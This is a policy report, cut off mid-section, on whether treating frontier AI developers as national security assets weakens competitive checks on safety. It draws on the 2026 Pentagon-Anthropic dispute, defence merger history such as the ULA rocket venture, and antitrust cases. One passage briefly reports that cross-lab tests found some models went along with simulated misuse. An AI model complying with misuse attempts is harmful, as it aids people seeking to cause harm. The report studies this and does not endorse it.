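# Does treating AI as a national security asset weaken competitive checks on safety?

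## Competition, safety and the meaning of a national security asset

Governments have long given special treatment to industries that their armed forces depend on, such as shipbuilding, aircraft, telephone networks and nuclear power. The United States now extends some of that treatment to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Officials buy the models for military use, keep some of the work secret, and have occasionally restricted a product or excluded a company from government contracts. *Security framing* means treating a technology or firm mainly as a matter of national security, in law, purchasing or policy. A firm treated this way is a national security asset, whether or not any statute designates it as one.

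AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Laws and regulators provide some of the restraint on a company's safety conduct. *Competitive checks* are the restraints that exist because a company can lose customers, staff and reputation to rivals. Treating AI as a national security asset could weaken these checks by protecting favoured companies, reducing the number of rivals or hiding what companies do. It could also do some good by easing the competitive pressure to hurry.

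### The frontier developers in late 2026

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near that level, so the companies that qualify change as models improve.

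Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives a short list of American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which began by building models, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, technology giants that build models alongside older businesses. Gul thinks the contest for the lead is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI has merged with the rocket company SpaceX, according to 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese profile of the leading American developers.

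How far the others trail depends on the measure. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the ranking for 16 to 22 November, in which Google's Gemini 4 models took the first three places, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The best-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, came 22nd with 1488 points against the leader's 1527. A gap of 39 points means that voters would pick the leader about 56 times in 100. The votes measure taste, though, and IT之家 warned against reading them as a test of ability. There are plenty of substitutes for someone who wants pleasant answers to everyday questions, but far fewer for someone who needs the best model for a hard technical job.

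China has many more companies near the frontier than the United States does. Gul counts dozens, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They give private buyers more choice but add little for the US Defense Department, which is not going to run a Chinese model on a classified network. The number of competitors therefore depends on who is buying. CNAS sees meaningful concentration among model developers and their suppliers of chips and data centres, although the White House considers AI not too concentrated.

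### What a security framing consists of

The most ordinary part of treating AI as a national security asset is buying it. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work. A large customer can also ask for a different product. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request.

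Classification limits information to people with a government clearance. It can cover both the use of a model and safety work. Anthropic's models, for example, were the first on the military's classified networks. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

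When two major defence suppliers plan to merge, the Defense Department assesses the deal and advises the antitrust agencies. This procedure predates the AI industry and developed around makers of aircraft, ships and missiles, but the merger of xAI with SpaceX put a model developer inside a large defence contractor.

In February 2026 the Defense Department issued a *supply-chain-risk designation* against Anthropic, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts its use in government work. Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). The department relied on two separate laws, and the courts have split. On 25 September an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of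 Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In the parallel case, district judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August, and her ruling remained in effect. The computer industry's trade association, CCIA, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court had left contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk.

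Emergency powers let the executive act on a company quickly and without new legislation. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers. President Biden also used it in a 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Export controls can work just as fast. On 12 June 2026 the government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,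 2026). Whatever its merits, the order slowed a release, which shows that security powers can restrain a developer as well as shelter one.

### Five competitive checks

Buyers who distrust a model can switch to another developer, and developers know this. By September 2026 the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the department left because it found Anthropic's limits too tight. The threat of losing customers pushes developers toward whatever those customers want, which may be less caution. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be warier buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge the risks, and notes that it is harder for outsiders to see how a developer uses its own models internally.

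Rivals and outside researchers can expose faults in a company's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, and Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with simulated attempts at misuse. A competitor has the skill to find such faults and a commercial reason to talk about them. Independent researchers rely on competition less directly, because a company that wants to look more open than its rivals has a reason to give them access.

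In *comparison-based supervision*, a supervisor judges each firm against the performance of similar firms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how this might look for AI. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, and the grades ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute is a nonprofit and has no power to demand documents, but a regulator could have that power. The best firm in a ranking may still perform poorly. For example, the highest grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, was a D+. Comparison also does not reveal a fault that every firm shares. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, worries about a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same blind spots.

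When other firms can supply AI, the state can punish one without losing supply, though doing so can still be slow and expensive. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Defense Department, while removing Anthropic's models, added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to a staff portal that already offered Google's Gemini. A government with a single supplier would have to weigh every penalty against its own operations. Michael said the department's earlier reliance on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. He called the change of suppliers a success, but Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear in October whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

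Employees who can find similar work elsewhere risk less by objecting to their employer's approach to safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. This check is weaker when employees are unhappy with every company they could move to. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026, and moving from one to the other would do little for someone who has lost faith in both.

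### The pressure to release sooner

Competition also gives companies a reason to release sooner and test less. Suppose that two more months of tests would cut the risk of a serious accident. The public would get most of the benefit, while the developer would lose customers to competitors during the delay. With no competitor, most of those customers would wait. Each firm may prefer that all firms test for longer, yet find it unprofitable to be the first to do so. Formal race models describe this problem more exactly.

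The developers' promises fit this account. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 all four had weakened or voided those pledges, and that some had made them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. These written conditions make rivals' continued development a reason not to pause, although a company may cite its competitors as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

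Treating AI as a national security asset does not necessarily relieve this competitive pressure. CNAS observes that trying to stay ahead of other countries may lead to a race that puts speed ahead of worries about misuse and misbehaving models. Even if every American developer merged into one company, it would still compete with dozens of Chinese developers.

### What antitrust law does

*Antitrust* is US law against monopolisation, cartels and mergers that lessen competition; most other countries call it competition law. Two federal agencies enforce it. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division brings civil cases, as well as criminal cases against rivals that fix prices or rig bids. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings only civil cases. Both agencies review mergers, dividing the work largely by which one knows the industry better.

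Companies planning a large merger must notify the agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, before they complete it. An agency that objects can ask a court to block the deal. The test, from the Clayton Act of 1914, is whether the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in some market. The word "may" turns the case into a forecast, and the forecast usually starts from market shares. The agencies square each firm's percentage share and add up the results to get a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Take four imaginary developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market:

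40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the two smallest merged, the figure would rise to 3,400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800, so the companies would have to explain why competition would survive. But if the market is defined to include the Chinese developers, every American company's share shrinks and the same merger looks less harmful.

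The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits a company from gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting rivals out. Winning customers with a better product is lawful, however large the company becomes. An antitrust case can open up a market without splitting the company. AT&T, which had a monopoly in long-distance telephone service, settled a case in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, free of charge. Corrigan adds that the settlement revealed inventions, including the answering machine, that AT&T had held back for fear of hurting its own business. A company without rivals can withhold useful inventions, and presumably unfavourable test results as well.

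Courts look at effects on competition because antitrust statutes are so broad. Taken literally, the Sherman Act's ban on contracts "in restraint of trade" would cover ordinary sales agreements, since every contract restricts what its parties can do. In 1911 the Supreme Court confined the ban to unreasonable restraints. Judges have since measured reasonableness by the effect on competition, and so on prices, output, quality and innovation. This means they don't have to weigh every public good against every other, but it also leaves safety and national security without an obvious place in the analysis.

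An aviation regulator can set a safety standard, inspect an aircraft and ground it, but no antitrust agency can order a developer to test a model for longer. Antitrust law would let a reckless developer dominate the market if it had won its customers fairly, and could block a merger between two careful ones. Safety may count as part of a product's quality when customers want it and firms compete to provide it. Otherwise antitrust protects safety only indirectly, by preserving the rivals that the five checks depend on. It can also hinder safety if developers fear that an agreement to delay risky releases would look like a cartel.

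### Two questions in one

This report's question has two parts: whether treating AI as a national security asset removes competitive checks on safety, and whether safety suffers if it does.

Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. A government might approve a merger that left customers with no alternative, yet the merger could lead to longer testing because developers were no longer racing. CNAS warns that a single developer could become too big to fail and hard for the government to control, while having many developers would make it harder to limit access to powerful models and to agree on safe practice. A security framing could also leave competitive checks in place but change what they reward. In 2026, the Defense Department had several developers to choose from, and it used that choice against the one that would not drop its limits.

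## How the Defense Department's view can decide a merger

The Defense Department can advise on a merger but cannot approve or block it. Yet William Kovacic, who sat on the FTC from 2006 to 2011, writes in *Competition Policy Retrospective* that the department's view is ordinarily decisive when its suppliers merge. He voted on the best-documented example, the merger of the only two companies that could launch the government's larger satellites. The department supported that monopoly because it expected the rockets to fail less often, so the case tests a claim about safety as well as one about competition.

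### From notification to recommendation

During the 30-day wait after two companies give notice of a merger, the reviewing agency can demand more documents, which is called a second request. The companies then have to supply the documents and usually wait another 30 days. Meanwhile, the Defense Department does its own assessment if the deal involves a "major defense supplier".

The Department of Defense's *Review of Mergers, Acquisitions, Joint Ventures, Investments, and Strategic Alliances* (Directive 5000.62, 2017) sets the rules. The official in charge of industrial policy collects opinions from the military programmes that buy from the companies, then drafts a position with the department's procurement lawyers. They must consider national security, competition for present and future contracts, other suppliers' access to essential parts, and likely savings. The directive does not weight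 these factors, so it leaves open how much lost competition a security benefit can justify. The draft goes to the under secretary for acquisition, and the general counsel sends the final position to the antitrust agency.

The armed services may not give their own views of a merger to the antitrust agency, the press or investors without permission. The agency can ask to interview the military's buyers, but otherwise it hears only the department's official opinion. This rule prevents the confusion of earlier cases, in which officials contradicted each other, but it also makes it easier for the department to withhold an engineer's doubts from the agency.

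The department used to learn of most deals from the antitrust agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, criticised the department's merger reviews in 2023. Since February 2026, the department has asked companies to notify it when they notify those agencies, according to Mondaq's *New Guidance for Defense Sector M&A Review*. The request covers deals involving listed critical technologies, and the law may not strictly require everything the department now expects, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *DoD Issues New Section 857 Guidance*.

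A merger of two frontier developers could easily fall under this procedure. Officials may designate a company as a major defense supplier if its technology is "potentially significant to defense capabilities", even if the company has never sold anything to the military.

### An argument that rarely reaches a judge

In the Defense Science Board's *Antitrust Aspects of Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994), a panel that included antitrust lawyers and economists advised the Defense Department on how to take part in merger reviews. The panel wrote that, strictly speaking, national security cannot make up for a merger's harm to competition. It cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety.

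Judges still have some room to consider security. The government usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which stops a merger until a full trial, and the judge considers the public interest when deciding whether to grant one. But the panel found no case in which this had saved an otherwise illegal defence merger. Courts had ruled on four government challenges to defence mergers and blocked the deal each time.

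In one 1989 case, the two cheapest producers of a part for night-vision equipment wanted to merge. The judge accepted that the merger might strengthen national defence but blocked it anyway. The companies' competing bids for the military's last large order then saved the government an estimated $23 million, and the FTC later let them merge.

In the other case, in 1992, the only two makers of certain tank ammunition wanted to merge. Some people in the Army favoured the merger, but the department's leaders allowed the Army's witness to say only that it had no objection and took no official position on the antitrust questions. The judge remarked that there was no official view and blocked the deal. Kovacic suspects that clear support from the department would have changed the result.

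The department had not formally backed the merger in any of the four cases, so the government's perfect record is poor evidence of how a court would rule on a merger the department wanted. Over the same fifteen years, the antitrust agencies let through about 300 other defence mergers.

The panel advised the department to take its security arguments to the antitrust agencies, which are free to consider them when deciding whether to sue. Kovacic writes that neither agency wants to face Defense Department witnesses in court, because a judge will probably trust them about what national security requires. In 2013, for example, the FTC concluded that a merger of the rocket-engine makers Aerojet and Rocketdyne would create a monopoly in certain control systems and raise prices, but it dropped the case because the department supported the merger. A security argument that looks legally weak can therefore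 succeed because no judge rules on it.

The panel did not want the department to use this influence often. It thought that most claims about national security were claims about efficiency, such as a better weapon or a lower price, and that the agencies should demand the usual evidence for them. It reserved the term "national security" for a factory or design team that the country could not do without. Even when the military could support only one supplier, the panel nearly always preferred a final "winner-take-all" contest to a merger. The government would get one last competitive price, and the winner could hire the loser's best staff. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* draws twelve cases from the wider history of security arguments in antitrust, which covers more than mergers.

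### The defence mergers of the 1990s

The panel was writing during a collapse in military orders, and it expected the department's spending on equipment to be 68% lower in 1995 than in 1985. A half-empty factory has to spread its fixed costs over fewer weapons, and many defense contracts passed those costs on to the government.

In 1993, at a dinner the industry came to call the "Last Supper", Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, told the heads of the largest contractors that the budget could not support them all. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*, a Pentagon study that year found that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three. Perry later said that he expected companies to go out of business and that the government would "stand by and watch it happen".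 But the government also helped by letting contractors claim restructuring costs. By March 1997 it had allowed more than $700 million in claims, expecting to save nearly $4 billion.

GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1998) counted fifty mergers in a few years. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) concluded that the industry was more concentrated than at any time in half a century. The auditors had seen no harm to military programmes, but they warned that many of the mergers were too recent to judge. In 2022 the Defense Department reported that aerospace and defence had gone from 51 prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, to 5 since the 1990s. Lenient merger review does not explain all of that fall, because the budget cuts would have driven some companies out anyway.

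The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan studied how the mergers affected military purchasing by comparing product markets where the largest deals raised concentration much more with those where they raised it less. Where concentration rose, the department awarded more money without competition or after receiving a single bid. It also relied more on contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs and less on fixed-price contracts. But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of major weapons. They thought the government's power as the main customer had kept prices down.

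That result is reassuring about cost, but it doesn't show whether the weapons became more or less reliable. It also may not apply to AI, because the Defense Department is often the only customer for a missile, while frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere and could more easily refuse the department's terms.

### A monopoly in rocket launches

In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced that they would combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance (ULA). Boeing made the Delta rockets and Lockheed made the Atlas. No other American company could launch the government's medium and heavy satellites, and the government would not use foreign rockets. The two companies were rivals, and Lockheed was suing Boeing for misconduct in an earlier contest for launch contracts. The Air Force had suspended Boeing's rocket business from new government work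 in 2003 over its conduct in that contest.

The FTC's staff opposed the venture. Moiseyev (2006), an official in the FTC's mergers division, wrote to the Defense Department in July 2006 that it would create a lasting monopoly and would probably break the law unless some other public interest justified it. He did not expect a new competitor to arrive in time, because designing a rocket took many years and more than a billion dollars. The government would also hesitate to put a satellite that had cost a billion dollars and taken five years to build on an unproven rocket. SpaceX, then a young company, had not yet completed a successful launch. Boeing and Lockheed promised to save about $150 million a year, but Moiseyev doubted that a monopoly would pass on much of the savings.

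Moiseyev also expected competition to make launches more reliable. The Defense Department planned to divide its launches between the two companies, but it could give extra ones to whichever did better. He thought this would encourage both to build reliable rockets and respond quickly to problems.

The Department of Defense (2006) replied in an August letter to the FTC's chairman. It accepted that, on the most pessimistic view, the venture would almost certainly lead to higher prices in the long run and less innovation. It also agreed that the savings were too small to justify the loss of competition. It still supported the merger because it believed fewer launches would fail as a result.

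The department reasoned that crews make fewer mistakes when they build and launch rockets more often. Its records for two older rockets, from 1973 to 2003, showed a lower risk of failure when the launch rate was higher. The market for commercial launches had collapsed, leaving too little work to keep two crews in practice. The department calculated that each crew was launching so rarely that the risk of failure had become unacceptable. A single workforce would handle every launch and gain experience faster.

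ULA would continue to make both the Atlas and the Delta, so that a fault in one would not ground the other. After a failure, a rocket took seven months on average to return to service, and sometimes as long as 23. The department also expected engineers to share solutions more quickly. Boeing had recently used Lockheed's batteries to fix a problem with its Delta IV, but only after the companies had spent more than two months on the contract.

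The evidence from past launches was suggestive, but a rocket's reliability could also affect its launch rate, since a failure grounds the rocket and a good record attracts more customers. Still, the department's argument was far more specific than a general appeal to national security. The department named a cause of accidents and explained how the merger would reduce it, so later observers could check the claim.

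### Why the FTC did not sue

In October 2006 the FTC voted 5–0 to let the venture go ahead under a settlement with three conditions. ULA had to cooperate on equal terms with every maker of government satellites. The satellite businesses of Boeing and Lockheed had to give other launch companies fair consideration. All three firms had to protect confidential information from competitors that they received. These conditions did not restore competition between the Atlas and the Delta. The FTC said it did not address that loss because the Defense Department judged the security benefits to be greater.

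The conditions set no reliability target either. The department intended to encourage successful missions through payments in its own contracts. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, wrote that she "reluctantly" gave the department the benefit of the doubt.

Kovacic says the commissioners thought they had few options. To win in court, the FTC would have had to attack the department's technical analysis or suggest that Boeing and Lockheed had too much influence over it. Kovacic thought a judge was unlikely to prefer the FTC's opinion on national security to the department's. Winning might also have achieved little, because the department could have announced that it would buy from only one company and let the two compete for the role. The 1994 panel had recommended such a contest in place of a merger. A presidential policy requiring two families of rockets prevented the department from relying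 on one company, though the department might have had the policy relaxed.

The investigation was less thorough than usual. The FTC issued a second request but never insisted that the companies comply in full. Kovacic calls this an "unfortunate lapse", since the missing documents might have helped the commissioners judge the efficiency claims. The FTC did persuade the department to explain its reasons in a public letter. It also obtained spoken promises from the department and NASA to help new launch companies qualify, but did not write these promises into the settlement.

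### The shipyard merger that the department opposed

The department has opposed some mergers between its suppliers. In 2001 General Dynamics tried to buy Newport News Shipbuilding, a purchase that would have left the United States with a single builder of nuclear-powered ships. The Justice Department sued to stop it that October, and the Defense Department was ready to testify on the Justice Department's side. A few years earlier, the two departments had worked together against Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy Northrop Grumman, which the companies abandoned.

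In its letter about ULA, the Defense Department had to explain why this monopoly was acceptable when the one a shipyard merger would have created was not. It admitted that the shipyard merger might have brought similar benefits, including a combined workforce and shared technical knowledge. But it saw no comparable gain in anything as critical to shipbuilding as reliability is to a launch, so it found no security interest that could justify the loss of competition. According to Kovacic, the main fear was that a monopoly would produce fewer new ideas in submarine design.

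The distinction is reasonable, but the Defense Department drew it alone. The department was the crucial witness in both cases, supporting the Justice Department in the shipyard case and ready to oppose the FTC in the rocket case. A security framing can therefore help preserve competition when the military wants a choice of suppliers. But the check then depends on what the military wants to buy, which may have little to do with anyone else's safety.

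### Whether the monopoly made launches safer

By 30 July 2020 ULA had completed 140 launches without a failure. Some simple arithmetic shows how good that is. Kovacic gives a rise in reliability from 95% to 98% as an example of a worthwhile improvement. If every launch had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the probability of 140 successes in a row would be:

At 95% reliability: 0.95¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0008

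At 98% reliability: 0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.06

ULA's rockets were therefore very probably more than 95% reliable, and quite likely more than 98%. The count of successes is the company's own and is slightly generous, because it includes a June 2007 Atlas V launch whose upper stage shut down too early and left its satellites in a lower orbit than planned. The customer still called the mission a success.

The record does not establish that the merger was responsible. Both rockets were fairly new in 2006, and new rockets tend to become more reliable as engineers correct early faults, so two separate companies might have made the same progress. The teams also combined less than the department had expected. ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, said in 2018 that the staffs of the two rocket lines "didn't really mix all that much" and had kept their own cultures. Kovacic calls what two independent firms would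 have achieved an "unanswerable counterfactual". He considers the FTC's decision sound on the evidence so far, but he voted for it and tells readers he is not a neutral observer.

Competition returned sooner than the FTC's staff had expected. SpaceX first reached orbit in September 2008, and NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract that year to carry cargo to the space station. NASA had decided to buy transport as a service instead of owning the vehicles, and was willing to tolerate some failures while new companies learned. Kovacic thinks this approach was crucial to SpaceX's success. The military was slower to allow competition. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over launches it had given to ULA without a competition, and broke ULA's monopoly on military launches in 2016. SpaceX charged about 40% less for its first Air Force launch than ULA had charged before, and ULA cut the price of its Atlas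 V by about a third.

ULA's record did not suffer after SpaceX arrived, at least up to 2020, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes companies careless. SpaceX was less cautious and lost several rockets, and critics, including ULA, accused it of taking risk too lightly. The government limited the danger by requiring SpaceX to prove itself before it carried the most sensitive satellites.

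Having a second supplier can also improve safety directly. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts. Ten years later, Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster faults while carrying two astronauts to the space station. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA could refuse to risk bringing them back on Starliner because it had another American spacecraft.

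The military had more choice in 2025 than in 2006, though it relied heavily on SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned missions among SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin (7). It had also moved some navigation satellite launches to SpaceX because ULA's new Vulcan rocket was late. SpaceX, which ended ULA's monopoly, has also been a frontier AI developer since its merger with xAI.

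The case for ULA does not transfer easily to AI. It depended on a shortage of launches, and frontier AI developers already have plenty of use to learn from. They could argue instead that a merger would combine scarce safety researchers or computing power. But the department had a strong reason to judge launch reliability correctly, because a failed launch destroyed the military's own satellites. Its incentive may be weaker for AI, since an accident could mostly harm people who have no part in the contract, and the military has been asking developers for models that refuse fewer requests.

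### How other countries divide the decision

In the ULA case, the FTC found that the merger would harm competition but allowed it because of its security benefits. In many other countries, separate bodies judge competition and security. The OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026), a background paper for competition officials from its mostly wealthy member countries, compares these arrangements.

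Germany's competition authority rules on a merger first. If it prohibits the deal, the economy minister can still authorise it for an overriding public interest, and has to defend that choice politically. Spain gives its cabinet a similar power. In France, the economy minister can take over a case after the competition authority's decision, on grounds such as industrial development. Under a 2021 law, Britain runs separate reviews, in which a government unit examines security and the Competition and Markets Authority examines competition. Poland has moved security reviews from its competition authority to government ministries.

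Israel allows a minister to exempt an arrangement from competition law for reasons of state security. The only known exemption, in 2015, concerned offshore gas fields. The Supreme Court upheld it but required the government to show security interests weighty enough to justify the harm to competition. Because the FTC decided not to challenge ULA, no judge considered whether security interests justified any harm to competition in that case.

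The OECD recommends that competition authorities consider a security concern only when they can express it as an effect on competition, such as dependence on one supplier or a loss of innovation. Judgements that rely on intelligence or foreign policy belong to the government. An authority can still consider security policy when it works out who competes with whom. In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which had pointed to competition from China. The Commission found that Chinese suppliers were unlikely to become credible bidders for European signalling contracts within five years, partly because some railway operators had security concerns about hiring them.

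The same reasoning could count against a merger of American AI developers. The military will not run Chinese models on classified networks, so the merging companies could not cite Chinese developers as proof that the military would still have a choice.

In 2023, when the conglomerate Hanwha bought a naval shipbuilder, South Korea's competition authority heard an argument much like the one for ULA. The companies argued that the purchase would strengthen the defence industry and that the state, as the only buyer, could control prices and specifications. The authority still saw a danger that Hanwha would disadvantage rival shipbuilders. It allowed the purchase but required Hanwha to treat rivals equally and protect their confidential information. The OECD describes ULA as an exceptional case, in which the benefits were credible and the government helped new competitors enter.

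BIAC, the business group that advises the OECD, complains in its submission *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) that parallel reviews impose significant costs on companies. A separate security decision also doesn't guarantee more competition, since a minister can approve a monopoly as readily as the Defense Department can recommend one. The main advantage of separate reviews is that the competition authority can first state what the public stands to lose, without having to predict whether a judge would side with the military.

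## How security arguments weaken antitrust cases

Security arguments have also helped companies accused of running a cartel or abusing a monopoly. These cases can last for years, which gives officials many chances to step in, and the government may need the defendant's help with something else in the meantime.

### What O'Keefe counted

In 2020 O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI, searched legal writing and court decisions for American antitrust cases in which national security or foreign policy had affected the outcome. O'Keefe reports twelve cases but lists only eleven in a table, with a separate discussion of the Qualcomm case, which was still undecided.

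For each case, O'Keefe recorded whether the conduct that broke antitrust law was also the security concern, whether the government acted or held back, and whether the president took part. O'Keefe also recorded whether security and economic aims conflicted and, if so, which prevailed. Security prevailed in five of the seven cases where they conflicted. Economic aims prevailed in the other two, which were among the three conflicts since the mid-1970s, and O'Keefe saw a trend in this. Around that time, economists were persuading lawyers and judges that antitrust law should focus on consumers and efficiency.

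The trend rests on very few cases, and one of them hardly fits. In 2015 the Defense Department thought the antitrust agencies were too lenient and proposed a law that would let it block mergers itself. It withdrew the proposal after the agencies objected. O'Keefe counts this as a win for economics, but the security officials wanted stricter enforcement, so the case doesn't show that antitrust agencies can resist pressure for leniency. O'Keefe also warns that sensitive advice may have left no accessible record. If officials privately persuaded an agency not to investigate, the case would probably not appear in the study.

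During the Second World War, the War and Navy departments openly complained that antitrust investigations were disrupting production, and President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust work from March 1942 to June 1945, delaying about 25 cases. But the Justice Department still pursued Standard Oil, which had shared a process for making synthetic rubber with the German company I.G. Farben while refusing to reveal it to the US Navy. Under the settlement, anyone who asked could use the rubber patents for free for the rest of the war. Security concerns strengthened this case because the cartel was holding back a material the military needed.

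O'Keefe found only one case of the US government using antitrust against a company to serve an unrelated foreign policy aim. Officials postponed a suit against the banana company United Fruit while Guatemala's left-wing government was seizing the company's land. After a US-backed coup in 1954, they revived it, partly to show that Washington did not work for United Fruit. O'Keefe worried that officials might one day threaten a technology company with antitrust action to make it abandon a principle such as pacifism. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was also about a developer's principles, but the department used supply-chain law rather than antitrust.

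### The oil companies the government needed

Since the 1920s, seven oil companies, five of them American, had made agreements to divide markets and fix prices. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation. His security advisers warned that a prosecution would feed Soviet propaganda, but Truman decided that the cartel did more harm than an investigation would. For example, the companies' Saudi venture, Aramco, had charged the US Navy more for oil than it charged France or Uruguay.

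The government soon needed the same companies. Iran had nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, and Britain had responded with a boycott. The State Department wanted the big oil companies to form a consortium that would bring Iranian oil back to the market, while the Justice Department preferred a loan to Iran. Truman chose the consortium, and to make it possible he reduced the criminal case to a civil one.

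The companies already had enough oil from other countries. They told the Eisenhower administration that they would join only in the interest of national security, and only with immunity from antitrust law for their work in Iran. The Justice Department agreed, and then had to drop its allegations about oil production and refining because it could hardly challenge arrangements like the one it had just approved.

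Even the judge deferred to the State Department. When the government's lawyers asked for documents from the companies' foreign subsidiaries, he consulted the department, received a noncommittal answer and refused the request. He ordered the companies to produce the documents only after the department agreed. The Justice Department eventually settled with three of the American companies, and in 1968 it dropped the case against the other two.

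Officials gave up the case one part at a time, usually because they wanted the companies' cooperation in a foreign crisis. A frontier developer could gain similar bargaining power if the government came to rely on its models.

### A Defense Secretary overruled

In 1949, in the first of two attempts to break up AT&T, the Justice Department sued to separate the telephone monopoly from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which also did weapons work. The Defense Department objected, and the 1956 settlement left the company whole but opened its patents to others. O'Keefe's table does not include the 1949 suit.

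The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Before the breakup, AT&T controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment, according to *Unleashing Innovation the American Way*, a speech Slater (2025) gave as head of the department's Antitrust Division. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was "the most important communication net we have" for the country's strategic systems. He had already asked the attorney general to dismiss the suit.

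William Baxter, who then led the Antitrust Division, continued the case against AT&T, and President Reagan backed him. In a 1982 settlement AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. A Defense Secretary's objection is therefore not always decisive, but it took a president to overrule this one. Presidents took part in five of O'Keefe's seven conflicts. AT&T was also in a weaker position than the oil companies had been, because the Pentagon would still have a telephone network after the breakup, whereas the State Department's plan for Iran could not work if the oil companies refused to join.

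### Qualcomm's year of delay

Qualcomm made modem chips, which connect phones to cellular networks, and owned patents that phone makers had to use. It sold chips only to phone makers that had licensed its patents. The FTC sued in January 2017, arguing that Qualcomm was using its hold over chips to harm competing chip makers. In May 2019 Judge Lucy Koh agreed and ordered the company to change its practices worldwide.

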